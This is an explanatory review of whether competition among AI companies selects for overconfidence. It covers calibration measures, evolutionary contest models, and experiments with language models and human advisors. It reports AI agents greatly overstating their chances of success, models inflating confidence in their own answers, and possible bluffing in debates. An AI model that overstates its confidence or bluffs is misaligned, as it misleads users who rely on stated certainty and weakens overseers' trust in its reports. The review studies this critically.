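# Does competition between AI systems select for overconfidence?

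## What overconfidence means in an AI system and how deployment could select for it

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. A chatbot that claims to be 90% sure of each of its answers but gets 70% of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Most chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how text continues. The same models drive "agents", which carry out tasks such as repairing software with little supervision. Users often cannot check what these systems tell them, so how certain a system sounds is one of the few cues they have to whether it is right.

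AI companies compete for those users. One hypothesis is that this competition favours overconfidence, even if no one intends it. If people mistake confidence for accuracy, they will choose systems that overclaim, developers will copy what sells, and systems that express doubt will lose users. But confident errors also annoy and harm the people who discover them, so competition could instead discourage overconfidence. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

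### Three kinds of overconfidence, and two places to look for it

Psychologists who study overconfidence in people have used the word for different things. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. If she believes she came top of the class when half the class beat her, that is overplacement. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. For example, when people estimate quantities such as the length of the Nile by giving ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

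The three need not occur together. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores and yet believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy attribute this to limited information rather than vanity. Someone who expected five out of ten and scored two has only a rough sense of how she did, so she might estimate three or four. She knows even less about how the other students did, so her guess about their scores stays closer to five.

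Tests of AI systems mostly measure a model's confidence that a particular answer is correct. For a single answer, overestimation and overprecision are the same, because being too certain of the answer means overestimating the chance that it is correct. Overplacement matters mainly in contests over resources, where each side has to judge whether it is stronger than the other.

Language models have both internal and stated confidence. Internal confidence is the probability a model gives to an answer, such as "B" on a multiple-choice question, which researchers can measure because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Stated confidence is what the reader sees, whether a number, a hedge or a flat assertion. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 openly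 available models and found an average correlation across answers of only 0.135. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 in four models, and each signal separately helped to predict when a model would decline to answer. Users of commercial chatbots rarely have access to internal confidence, so a market can respond directly only to stated confidence.

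### Measuring the gap

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the claims that a calibrated assistant holds with 70% confidence are true. Suppose an assistant answers ten multiple-choice questions, stating 90% confidence on five and 30% on the other five.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus accuracy | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
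| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +30 points | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 40% | −10 points | 2 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.25 |
| All ten (mean 60%) | 10 | 5 | 50% | +10 points | 2.90 |

The simplest measure is mean confidence minus accuracy, which is 10 points here. It understates the assistant's miscalibration because the underclaiming in the second row offsets part of the overclaiming in the first. Expected calibration error avoids this by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence, taking the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers, which gives 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. The result depends on the bins, and falls to 0.10 if all ten answers go into one.

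The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The assistant scores 2.90 / 10 = 0.29. Had it said 50% every time it would have scored 0.25, and had it said 60% on the first five and 40% on the others, 0.24. The reason is general. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the assistant states p, the expected score is

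q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. A formula that gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. The second term reflects how uncertain the answer is, and honest reporting doesn't reduce it. A Brier score therefore depends on both calibration and knowledge, so a knowledgeable model that is somewhat overconfident can beat a perfectly calibrated model with little knowledge.

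### How developers make a chatbot, and where selection can act

Development starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. If 60% of comparable passages continue in a certain way, the model does best by giving that continuation a probability of 60%, so pretraining pushes the model towards calibration. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same objective to examples of good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For some tasks, the reward depends on a checkable result, such as whether code passes its tests. For others, people choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and uses those predictions to score the chatbot's answers. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly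 on the pairs.

These later stages tend to raise confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, attribute this to the training objective. If one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, the first earns more reward, so training keeps moving probability towards it. Nothing in the reward stops this at 60%, so the model ends up nearly certain. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) derives a similar result for checkable rewards that score a whole answer as right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the internal confidence of six open models before and after this later training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points, while expected calibration error rose by about 13.

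Selection, meaning any process that keeps, copies or buys some systems more than others according to how they behave, can act at four points:

- Training rewards favour some kinds of answer over others inside a single model, and a reward model may itself have a bias towards confident wording.
- Launch tests decide which of several candidate versions a company releases.
- Leaderboards, the public rankings of models by test score or by votes, steer attention and money, and show rivals what to imitate.
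- Purchases decide which products survive, as people and firms subscribe, renew or leave.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which benchmark results drive deployment and funding, high-scoring models attract more use, and heavily used models have more descendants because developers build later models from earlier ones and reuse their data. This process is closer to breeding than to natural selection because developers can look ahead. A company that measures calibration before launch can keep the calibrated candidate even if trial users prefer a less calibrated one.

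### The arithmetic of market share

A small equation shows how a slight advantage accumulates. Let s_i be the market share of system i this month and w_i its growth factor, which is how well it keeps and gains users. Next month's share is

s_i' = s_i w_i / Σ_j s_j w_j

Each share grows in proportion to its factor, and the division makes the shares add up to one again. Accuracy is not a term in the equation, so it affects the outcome only if it affects w.

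Suppose two equally accurate assistants each start with half the market, but one states calibrated confidence and the other overclaims. If users return to the overclaiming assistant 5% more each month, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of 1.05 a month. After a year the ratio is 1.05¹², or about 1.80, which gives the overclaiming assistant 64% of the market. If users instead discover its errors and return to it 5% less each month, the ratio after a year is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, which gives it 35%.

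Whether overclaiming gains or loses users can depend on how often they discover mistakes and what they do then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a confident tone brings in 5% more users a month, but each month 20% of users catch the assistant in a confident mistake and half of those leave. The loss is 10%, for a net effect of minus 5%. If only 8% of users catch a mistake, the loss is 4%, and overclaiming still produces a net gain of 1%.

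### What the hypothesis requires

Competition can spread overconfidence only if four conditions hold: systems vary in stated confidence, buyers respond to it, later models inherit it, and penalties for errors don't cancel the gain. The first three match the standard conditions for evolution by selection (variation, differential propagation and heredity), which *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The fourth determines whether selection favors overconfidence or works against it.

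Models vary widely in how closely their stated confidence matches whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, and their Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. A model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6, which shared the best score, was underconfident on all four types of question. Some evidence also suggests that stated confidence behaves like a stable trait of a model. In a case study of six frontier models, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), differences between models in average confidence were large and highly reliable. Yet for five of the six, a model's confidence in a particular answer either did not predict whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was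 wrong. A buyer who picks the more confident-sounding system may be responding to little more than how that model usually expresses itself.

Heredity is harder to judge, though overconfidence seems to be loosely heritable. One route is distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of another. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports a teacher model with 74.5% average confidence and 44.7% accuracy, whose student, after standard distillation, showed 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. A student can become overconfident even when its teacher is right. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that in some of these methods the teacher has the solution in front of it, and the student learns to sound equally sure without having seen it. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the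 transfer of calibration to smaller agents as largely untested. Calibration can also shift sharply between releases of a company's models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models at the time, had the worst score on ConfidenceBench and did worse than the generation before it.

Testing a model alone cannot show whether buyers respond to confidence or whether a system is penalized enough for its errors, because both depend on people and institutions.

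### How overconfident the systems are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

The nine-point gap is an average over very different cases. On the easier sets, science trivia and reading comprehension, nearly all the models were underconfident. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues had the models guess a person's age at death from sex and a minimum age, then state the chance that the guess fell within a given number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. With a one-year margin, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%; with a twenty-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence fell as the task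 got harder, but by much less than the true probability did. Models that reason step by step before answering were much better calibrated on this task, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

Larger gaps appear when agents judge whole pieces of work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 100 software repair tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

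| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before any work had begun, Gemini's average prediction was 99%. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was right, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT, this change lowered every estimate by a similar amount without making it better at telling good repairs from bad. The tasks were hard and there were only a hundred of them, but gaps of 34 to 55 points leave little doubt that the models were overconfident. The figures describe models from around the start of 2026, and all three now have stronger successors.

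Models are overconfident partly because they are judging their own work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and the same answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. Across the six open models, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers elicited it. GPT-5.2 showed a similar bias of 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

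### Why overconfidence alone does not show selection

These gaps don't establish that the market rewards overconfidence, because other causes produce the same gaps. One is the choice of test. If confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones, so a sufficiently hard test makes almost any system look overconfident. Another is the mathematics of training. A reward for correct answers can drive a model towards certainty without any customers, even if nobody involved prefers confident answers to doubtful ones. Michael and colleagues do suggest that training on human preferences may raise stated confidence if people like assurance, but they did not test this.

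Even when selection is clearly occurring, it may be acting on a trait other than overconfidence. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated markets of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. Whenever one went bankrupt, an altered copy of a successful agent replaced it. In a market that charged agents for every token they wrote, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. No rule rewarded wrong answers, but terse agents paid less, and they got their sums wrong. Overconfidence could spread in the same way. If the training that makes models more accurate also makes them surer than they should be, buyers who want only accuracy will end up with overconfidence too.

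The same experiment included a neutral condition, in which agents were removed at random, regardless of performance. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that change was not statistically significant, but it shows why a baseline is needed. The way new versions arise can itself push a trait in one direction, and without a baseline an observer would attribute that change to the market. The real AI industry has no neutral condition, so separating the causes requires comparing systems that differ in little besides stated confidence and recording which one people choose.

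## A model of contests in which overconfidence wins, and a test with debating language models

Competitors in a mathematical model can differ only in confidence, unlike those in the AI industry. The best-known such model is by the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler (2011), who wanted to explain why people so often overrate themselves. They showed that overconfidence can spread through natural selection if the prizes are large enough relative to the losses from fighting over them, even though people who misjudge their own strength should make worse decisions and so be selected against.

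### The rules of the contest

Two individuals, i and j, find a resource worth r, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one claims it, that one gets r. If neither does, both get nothing. If both do, they fight, which reduces each one's payoff by c. The more capable one always wins, so the winner ends up with r − c and the loser with −c.

Individual i has capability h_i but cannot see its rival's capability exactly. It perceives h_j plus an error, which in the simplest (binomial) version of the model is +e or −e with equal probability. It may also misjudge itself by a fixed bias k_i, which is positive for an overconfident individual and negative for an underconfident one. It claims the resource whenever it appears to itself to be the stronger:

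h_i + k_i > h_j ± e

Its expected fitness is then

E(f) = p_W(r − c) + p_L(−c) + p_O(r)

where p_W is the probability that both claim and i wins, p_L the probability that both claim and i loses, and p_O the probability that i claims unopposed. Fitter individuals leave more descendants, who inherit their bias.

This overconfidence is overplacement, since it concerns strength relative to a rival. The bias doesn't make anyone stronger, and rivals never see it, so it can only change how often an individual makes a claim.

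### A worked example

Suppose the two capabilities differ by 0.3, the error e is 0.5 and the rival is unbiased. Consider an unbiased player who is the stronger. If it underestimates the rival by 0.5, it sees a lead of 0.8 and claims. If it overestimates the rival by 0.5, it sees a deficit of 0.2 and backs off. It therefore claims half the time. When it is the weaker, it sees either a lead of 0.2 or a deficit of 0.8, so it again claims half the time.

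In this case, the player has a bias of k = 0.5. When it is stronger, it sees a lead of 1.3 or 0.3 and always claims, so overconfidence stops it from backing off by mistake. When it is weaker, it sees a lead of 0.7 or a deficit of 0.3 and still claims half the time, so overconfidence here doesn't make it reckless.

The payoffs follow from the fitness formula with r = 2 and c = 1. When the unbiased player is stronger, it wins a fight a quarter of the time (gaining 1) and claims unopposed a quarter of the time (gaining 2), so it averages 0.75. The overconfident player, when stronger, does each half the time and averages 1.5. The last two columns assume that the player is equally often the stronger and the weaker.

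| Player's bias | Stronger, r = 2, c = 1 | Weaker, r = 2, c = 1 | Average, r = 2, c = 1 | Average, r = 1, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (k = 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 | −0.875 |
| Unbiased (k = 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.625 |
| Underconfident (k = −0.5) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.25 |

The order reverses when fighting does a lot of damage. At r = 1 and c = 4, even the winner of a fight loses 3, and overconfidence prompts extra claims that run into a rival half the time.

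### When overconfidence takes over

The example illustrates the mechanism, but it doesn't show when overconfidence takes over, because rivals in an evolving population don't stay unbiased. In the binomial model, everyone ends up overconfident if r/c is above 3/2 and underconfident if it is below 1/3. Between those values, overconfident and underconfident individuals coexist.

The same two thresholds appear when all three types in the example meet one another. The table shows the average payoff to the player named on the left, multiplied by eight to avoid fractions.

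| Player | Against underconfident | Against unbiased | Against overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 2r | 2r − c | 2r − c |
| Unbiased | 3r − c | 3r − 2c | 2r − 3c |
| Overconfident | 5r − c | 5r − 3c | 4r − 4c |

An overconfident population can keep out an underconfident newcomer only if 4r − 4c is greater than 2r − c, which means r/c must exceed 3/2. An underconfident population can keep out an overconfident newcomer only if 2r is greater than 5r − c, which means r/c must be below 1/3. An unbiased population can keep out overconfident newcomers only if r/c is below 1/2, and underconfident ones only if r/c is above 1. These conditions can't both hold, so an unbiased population is never stable in this case. It would be stable if the gap in capability were larger than the error, since unbiased players would then always know who was stronger.

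Johnson and Fowler also analysed a version in which the errors follow a normal distribution, so small errors are more common than large ones. In that version, overconfidence prevails once r/c exceeds about 0.7. At that ratio, even the winner of a fight loses more than it gains, but overconfidence is still an advantage because rivals often back off.

Greater uncertainty about rivals favours a larger bias. In the binomial version, the best positive bias is equal to the size of the error, e. A bias of +e cancels the worst overestimate of a rival, so a stronger individual never backs off. A larger bias only adds claims against rivals who are stronger.

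The mixed populations resemble those of Hawk-Dove, a classic game in evolutionary biology in which Hawks always fight for a resource and Doves always give way. When fights do enough harm, neither type can eliminate the other, because a rare Hawk takes the resource from every Dove it meets and a rare Dove avoids the injuries that Hawks inflict on each other. In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfident individuals act like Hawks and underconfident ones like Doves, though both still take some account of how strong the rival looks. With the payoffs in the table and r equal to c, two thirds of the population would be overconfident.

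### Whether evolution favours the belief or the behaviour

These contests reward a readiness to claim, and an inflated self-image is only one way to produce it. In a commentary published alongside the model, van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, point out that a perfectly rational player with an accurate view of its own strength could behave the same way. Knowing that rivals sometimes back off, it would claim even when the rival looked slightly stronger. Johnson and Fowler's individuals can't reason this way because they follow a fixed rule (fight if you think you are stronger), so evolution can improve their behaviour only by changing their beliefs. Van Veelen and Nowak leave open which description fits people better.

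The distinction matters for AI systems because their developers can change the rule directly. A company that wants its agent to attempt more tasks can lower the probability of success the agent requires before accepting one, so it doesn't need the agent to overestimate its chances.

Gannon and Zhang (2020) argue in *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence* that overconfidence can survive even among players who do reason about the game. All their players are equally strong, so each has a 50% chance of winning a fight, but they have different beliefs about that chance. In one of the cases they plot, the winner of a fight gets 6 and the loser gets 3, minus 2 each for fighting. A player who backs off gets 3. Against an opponent who is sure to fight, an unbiased player expects 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 from fighting, so it backs off. A player who believes its chance of winning is above two thirds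 will fight whatever the opponent does.

If players can see each other's confidence, unbiased players give way to very confident ones, who take the 6. When two very confident players meet, they get only 2.5 each, which limits how common such players become. Their stable share in this case is between 75% and 86%, a range rather than a single figure because an encounter between two less confident players has several equilibria and the model does not determine which one occurs.

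The result is weaker if confidence is hidden. Unbiased players can then do as well as overconfident ones by fighting some of the time, and the overconfident are sure to form a majority only if few players are exactly unbiased. Overconfidence also loses its advantage when fighting lowers payoffs so little that everyone fights, or so much that nobody does. It dies out if Gannon and Zhang make payoffs fall with the square of a player's error about its own chances, a penalty with the same form as the (p − q)² term in the expected Brier score. They contrast their contests with earlier economic models of asset markets, in which traders with accurate beliefs come to dominate, at least where they can trade on every possible outcome.

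The outcome also depends on how steeply selection favours the top. Overconfidence can lower the average payoff and still produce most of the top performers, and van Veelen and Nowak give roulette as an example. Suppose half of a large group stake all their money on red and the rest don't play. On a wheel with a single zero, the gamblers lose an average of 2.7% of their money. But 49% of them double it, so if only the richest tenth of the group survives, every survivor is a gambler. An industry in which a few firms take most of the revenue might select in this way, and its leaders' success would then be poor evidence that boldness increases the average payoff.

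### Adding bluffing and neighbours

*Bluffing promotes overconfidence on social networks* (Li, Cong and colleagues, 2014) includes bluffing, which Johnson and Fowler's model leaves out, and separates what players believe about their own capability from what they show others. An overconfident player adds a fixed amount to its own capability when deciding whether to claim a resource, and a bluffing player adds a fixed amount to the capability that others see. This distinction resembles the one between a language model's internal and stated confidence. Players sit on a grid, compete with their four neighbours, and tend to copy the confidence of neighbours who do better.

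Bluffing made overconfidence more common. A player who believes its neighbours' displays backs off too often, and overrating its own strength compensates for this. In simulations with r/c at 3, the overconfident share rose from 10% to 42.5% in one run and from 30% to 62.6% in another. Bluffing helped the weakest players most, in some conditions multiplying their payoffs more than eightfold, while the strongest never gained more than about a third. If the same holds for AI products, the companies with the weakest systems have the most to gain from making them sound capable.

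In Johnson and Fowler's model a larger r/c always helps overconfidence, but on the grid Li and colleagues found that overconfidence did best at moderate values and dropped sharply once r/c passed 2. Above that point so many players claim that fights become frequent, and fights reveal who is strong. Strong players with accurate self-images then do well, and their neighbours copy them. The position of the drop probably depends partly on the rule that a player who judges itself exactly equal to a neighbour claims only if r is more than twice c. The drop disappeared when players could copy bluffing as well as overconfidence, though the model favours bluffers by giving them no extra penalty when a fight exposes them.

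In a simulation of states at war, described in *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011), overconfidence also came to predominate across a wide range of settings. The simulation left out several benefits of appearing strong, such as deterring rivals, attracting allies and winning elections, so it may understate the advantage of overconfidence. For a chatbot, though, most of the benefit probably comes from effects of that kind.

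### What counts as a claim for an AI system

A chatbot gains mainly by persuading users that its answers are good. *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, by van der Weele and Schwardmann, reports that confidence helps people persuade others, but Johnson and Fowler's model does not include persuasion. In their model, overconfidence is pure self-deception, and it benefits individuals by leading them to make claims that more accurate individuals would not. The model therefore does not directly support the idea that users prefer chatbots that sound certain.

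The model fits better where an AI system decides whether to attempt something. An agent can accept or decline a job, and a chatbot can answer a question or admit that it doesn't know. If a cautious assistant declines, the user may turn to a bolder one, which then faces no competition for the task. This is the model's unopposed claim, worth r, which gives overconfidence much of its advantage.

For a provider, r would be the revenue from a completed task plus whatever the customer spends later. The cost c is harder to identify. In the model it is the cost of fighting a rival, so its nearest equivalent is what two companies spend competing for the same customer, including computing time, free trials, sales staff and price cuts. The model has no term for the damage from a wrong answer. An individual that claims unopposed gets all of r however weak it is, whereas a company that takes on a job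 its agent can't do may have to refund the customer or may lose them.

A small change to the model allows for this. Let q be the chance that the agent succeeds at a task it has claimed unopposed, and let l be the provider's loss if it fails. The claim is then worth

qr − (1 − q)l

which is positive only if q is greater than l/(r + l). With r = 2 and l = 1, claiming pays for any agent with more than a one-in-three chance of success. With l = 8, it needs a chance above 80%. A consumer chatbot is probably closer to the first case, because the user bears most of the cost of a wrong answer and may never discover it. An agent whose maker is paid only for working software and is liable for damage is closer to the second.

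Unjustified claims may also be less risky in AI markets than in Johnson and Fowler's model. In the model, when two individuals both claim a resource, the stronger one always wins, which keeps the overconfident in check. But when two chatbots give conflicting answers, a user who can't tell which is right may pick the worse one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave language models decisions of roughly this kind. They offered each model nine contracts to solve programming tasks. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, and it received the result before deciding on the next. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn about nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve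 would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

Every model overestimated its chances, and still did so after failing about half the tasks it could be offered. The models' decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, so the problem was the estimates themselves. Accepting a task with a true 30% chance of success loses 40 cents on average, but a model that estimates the chance at 60% accepts because its estimate implies an average gain of 20 cents. Overconfidence had no benefit here because there was no rival that might back down.

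The models responded differently to failure. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Yet its stated chances of success fell only a little, and it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. This is van Veelen and Nowak's point in reverse, since greater caution in accepting contracts made up for estimates that were still too high. A market that rewarded profits in this experiment would favour Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4.1 but do little to correct the estimates either model gave its users.

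### Debates between language models

Adding a rival makes the test more like a contest. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) arranged 60 debates among ten language models available in early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The six motions concerned public policy, such as whether the G20 countries should have to join a single carbon market. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The two sides wrote their openings without seeing each other's, but after that each could read all earlier rounds. After every speech, each model privately estimated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100, as if placing a bet.

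Only one side wins each debate, so well-calibrated debaters would put their chances of winning at 50% on average. The models' estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. Every model started above 50% on average, from 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. American college debaters are also overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen cite a survey in which the students put their chances at 65% on average, though their answers varied far more than the models' did.

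By the end of 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances of winning at 75% or more. Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible, which is slightly too strong. Two calibrated debaters could both be that confident in the same debate if each knew something the other didn't, but this could happen in at most a third of debates. For claims of 75% or more to come true at least 75% of the time, there must be at least two debates in which only one side makes such a claim for every debate in which both do.

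A model's confidence that it would win might have been justified if its opponent was weaker, so Prasad and Nguyen ran three more sets of debates in which each model faced a copy of itself and was told so.

| Condition | After opening | After closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told they were equally able | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
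| Copies, also told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, with each side's bets shown to the other | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Knowing that the opponent was a copy lowered confidence by about nine points but left it well above 50%. Telling the models the correct answer brought the opening average to exactly 50%, partly because errors cancelled out, with Gemini 2.0 Flash averaging 36% and GPT-4o mini 57%. Even then, confidence rose by seven points over the debate.

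Limited information could explain some of the initial overconfidence. A model that has just written a fluent speech but hasn't seen its opponent's has evidence only of its own strength. This resembles Moore and Healy's explanation of why people think they are better than others at easy tasks. Limited information can't explain why confidence kept rising after both sides had read nearly the same transcript. Asking the models to consider why the opponent might win cut the rise to about three points, which suggests that they had given too much weight to their own arguments.

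The condition with public bets is the most relevant to signalling, but its result is hard to interpret. Prasad and Nguyen describe it as a version of the debates in which models knew only that they faced an equal. If so, making bets public had almost no effect, since opening confidence was 63.5% in public and 64.1% in private. However, the prompt in their appendix also gives the models' chance of winning as exactly 50%. If they used that prompt, the result should be compared with the 50.0% that models stated privately after the same instruction. In that case, making bets public raised confidence by more than 13 points, which would look like bluffing.

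The experiment shows that language models on both sides become more confident during a contest, but not that confidence wins contests. Prasad and Nguyen used a panel of AI judges to decide the 60 debates between different models. The judges were unanimous in only 38% of them and favoured the side opposing the motion 72% of the time. The researchers concluded that they could not reliably say who had won, so we cannot check whether the more confident debaters did better. The design also gave confidence little chance to help. The judges read transcripts with the bets removed, so a high bet could not impress them, and no debater could withdraw, so none could win by default.

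## Experiments with human advisors who compete to sell advice

Johnson and Fowler's model of contests leaves out persuasion, which people who sell advice depend on. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, created small laboratory markets for advice to test whether competition makes sellers overstate their confidence. The sellers' incentive resembled a chatbot company's, because customers had to choose an advisor before they knew whether the advisor's answer was right.

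### A market in guesses about weight

Moore presented the work at a conference in May 2009, and two accounts from the following month describe the market. According to *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a Crossing Wall Street blog post that reproduces a *New Scientist* article, volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers.

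The advisors gave their advice as percentages assigned to weight ranges. *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) gives the example of an advisor who puts 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each adjacent range, while a more confident rival puts 100% on 170–179. Before choosing an advisor, buyers saw the percentages but not the weight ranges, so they could tell who was more confident without knowing what either would advise.

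The more confident advisors attracted more buyers from the start. Over the rounds, advisors concentrated their percentages on fewer ranges, but Ariely notes that their advice became no more accurate, so their overconfidence grew. In the later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but confidence influenced their choices more, so an advisor with a poor record could still do well by sounding sure.

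The escalation disappeared when each buyer faced a single advisor and only had to decide whether to buy. These advisors were still overconfident, and overconfidence still helped them sell, but competition made advisors more overconfident. This is probably because a lone advisor only has to seem worth the price, while one of four has to seem surer than the other three. The result also suggests that the escalation was mostly a change in how confident advisors tried to appear, since having rivals gave them no new information about anyone's weight and so no reason to be more certain.

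Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, call this kind of escalation a confidence "arms race." They say that if every political candidate expresses the greatest possible confidence, voters can no longer use confidence to tell the candidates apart. Voters then lose a useful signal, because confidence usually correlates with performance, though not strongly.

Competition still drove overconfidence in a third study, in which Radzevick and Moore used advisors who varied in quality. This variation gives buyers more reason to look at past results and gives the better advisors an honest way to stand out.

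These experiments come closer than any contest model to showing the effect hypothesised for AI. The advisors changed their behaviour over a few rounds, which is more like developers copying what sells than failing products leaving the market. But the design probably exaggerates the effect, because buyers could compare advisors only by their confidence and their record, while someone choosing between chatbots can also read the answers and judge the reasoning.

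### Why confidence sells

Psychologists have offered two explanations for why buyers behave this way. One is that people use a "confidence heuristic", which Price and Stone proposed in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), assuming that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, but both were right about the direction of the same number of stocks. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and in the third experiment confidence also affected how many correct calls they thought each advisor had made. Two thirds would rather have hired the overconfident advisor, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference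 for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

People can trust confidence even when they know it doesn't reflect ability. Moore and Bazerman describe an experiment in which observers bet money on which of two groups would do better on a maths quiz. The observers knew that researchers had picked one group at random to make more confident. They still bet on that group, and lost money because the two groups did about equally well.

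The rival account is the calibration hypothesis. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes their two experiments. In the first, 48 students read versions of a trial transcript. They believed a confident witness more than an uncertain one, but the reverse was true when the transcript showed that the witness had got the time of a theft wrong. The uncertain witness who made this mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none.

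In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. At first they found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident one more credible.

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, concluded that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy only until they get evidence about how well the two match. Both accounts therefore predict that confidence will help a source sell advice when buyers know nothing about its record, but they differ on what happens once buyers have seen it make mistakes.

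### Free feedback, no feedback and feedback for sale

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested the two accounts by varying confidence, accuracy and feedback separately. In their first study, 184 people, nearly all of them students, estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each estimate, they received advice from a fictional advisor, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and could then revise their answer.

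Each participant had one of four advisors. Two advisors stated an average confidence of 95%, and the other two stated an average of 30%. At each level of confidence, one advisor was right about all of the first five photographs and the other was wrong about all five, by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, every advisor gave correct advice without stating any confidence, and participants received no feedback. This let the researchers measure how much each advisor's earlier record still influenced participants.

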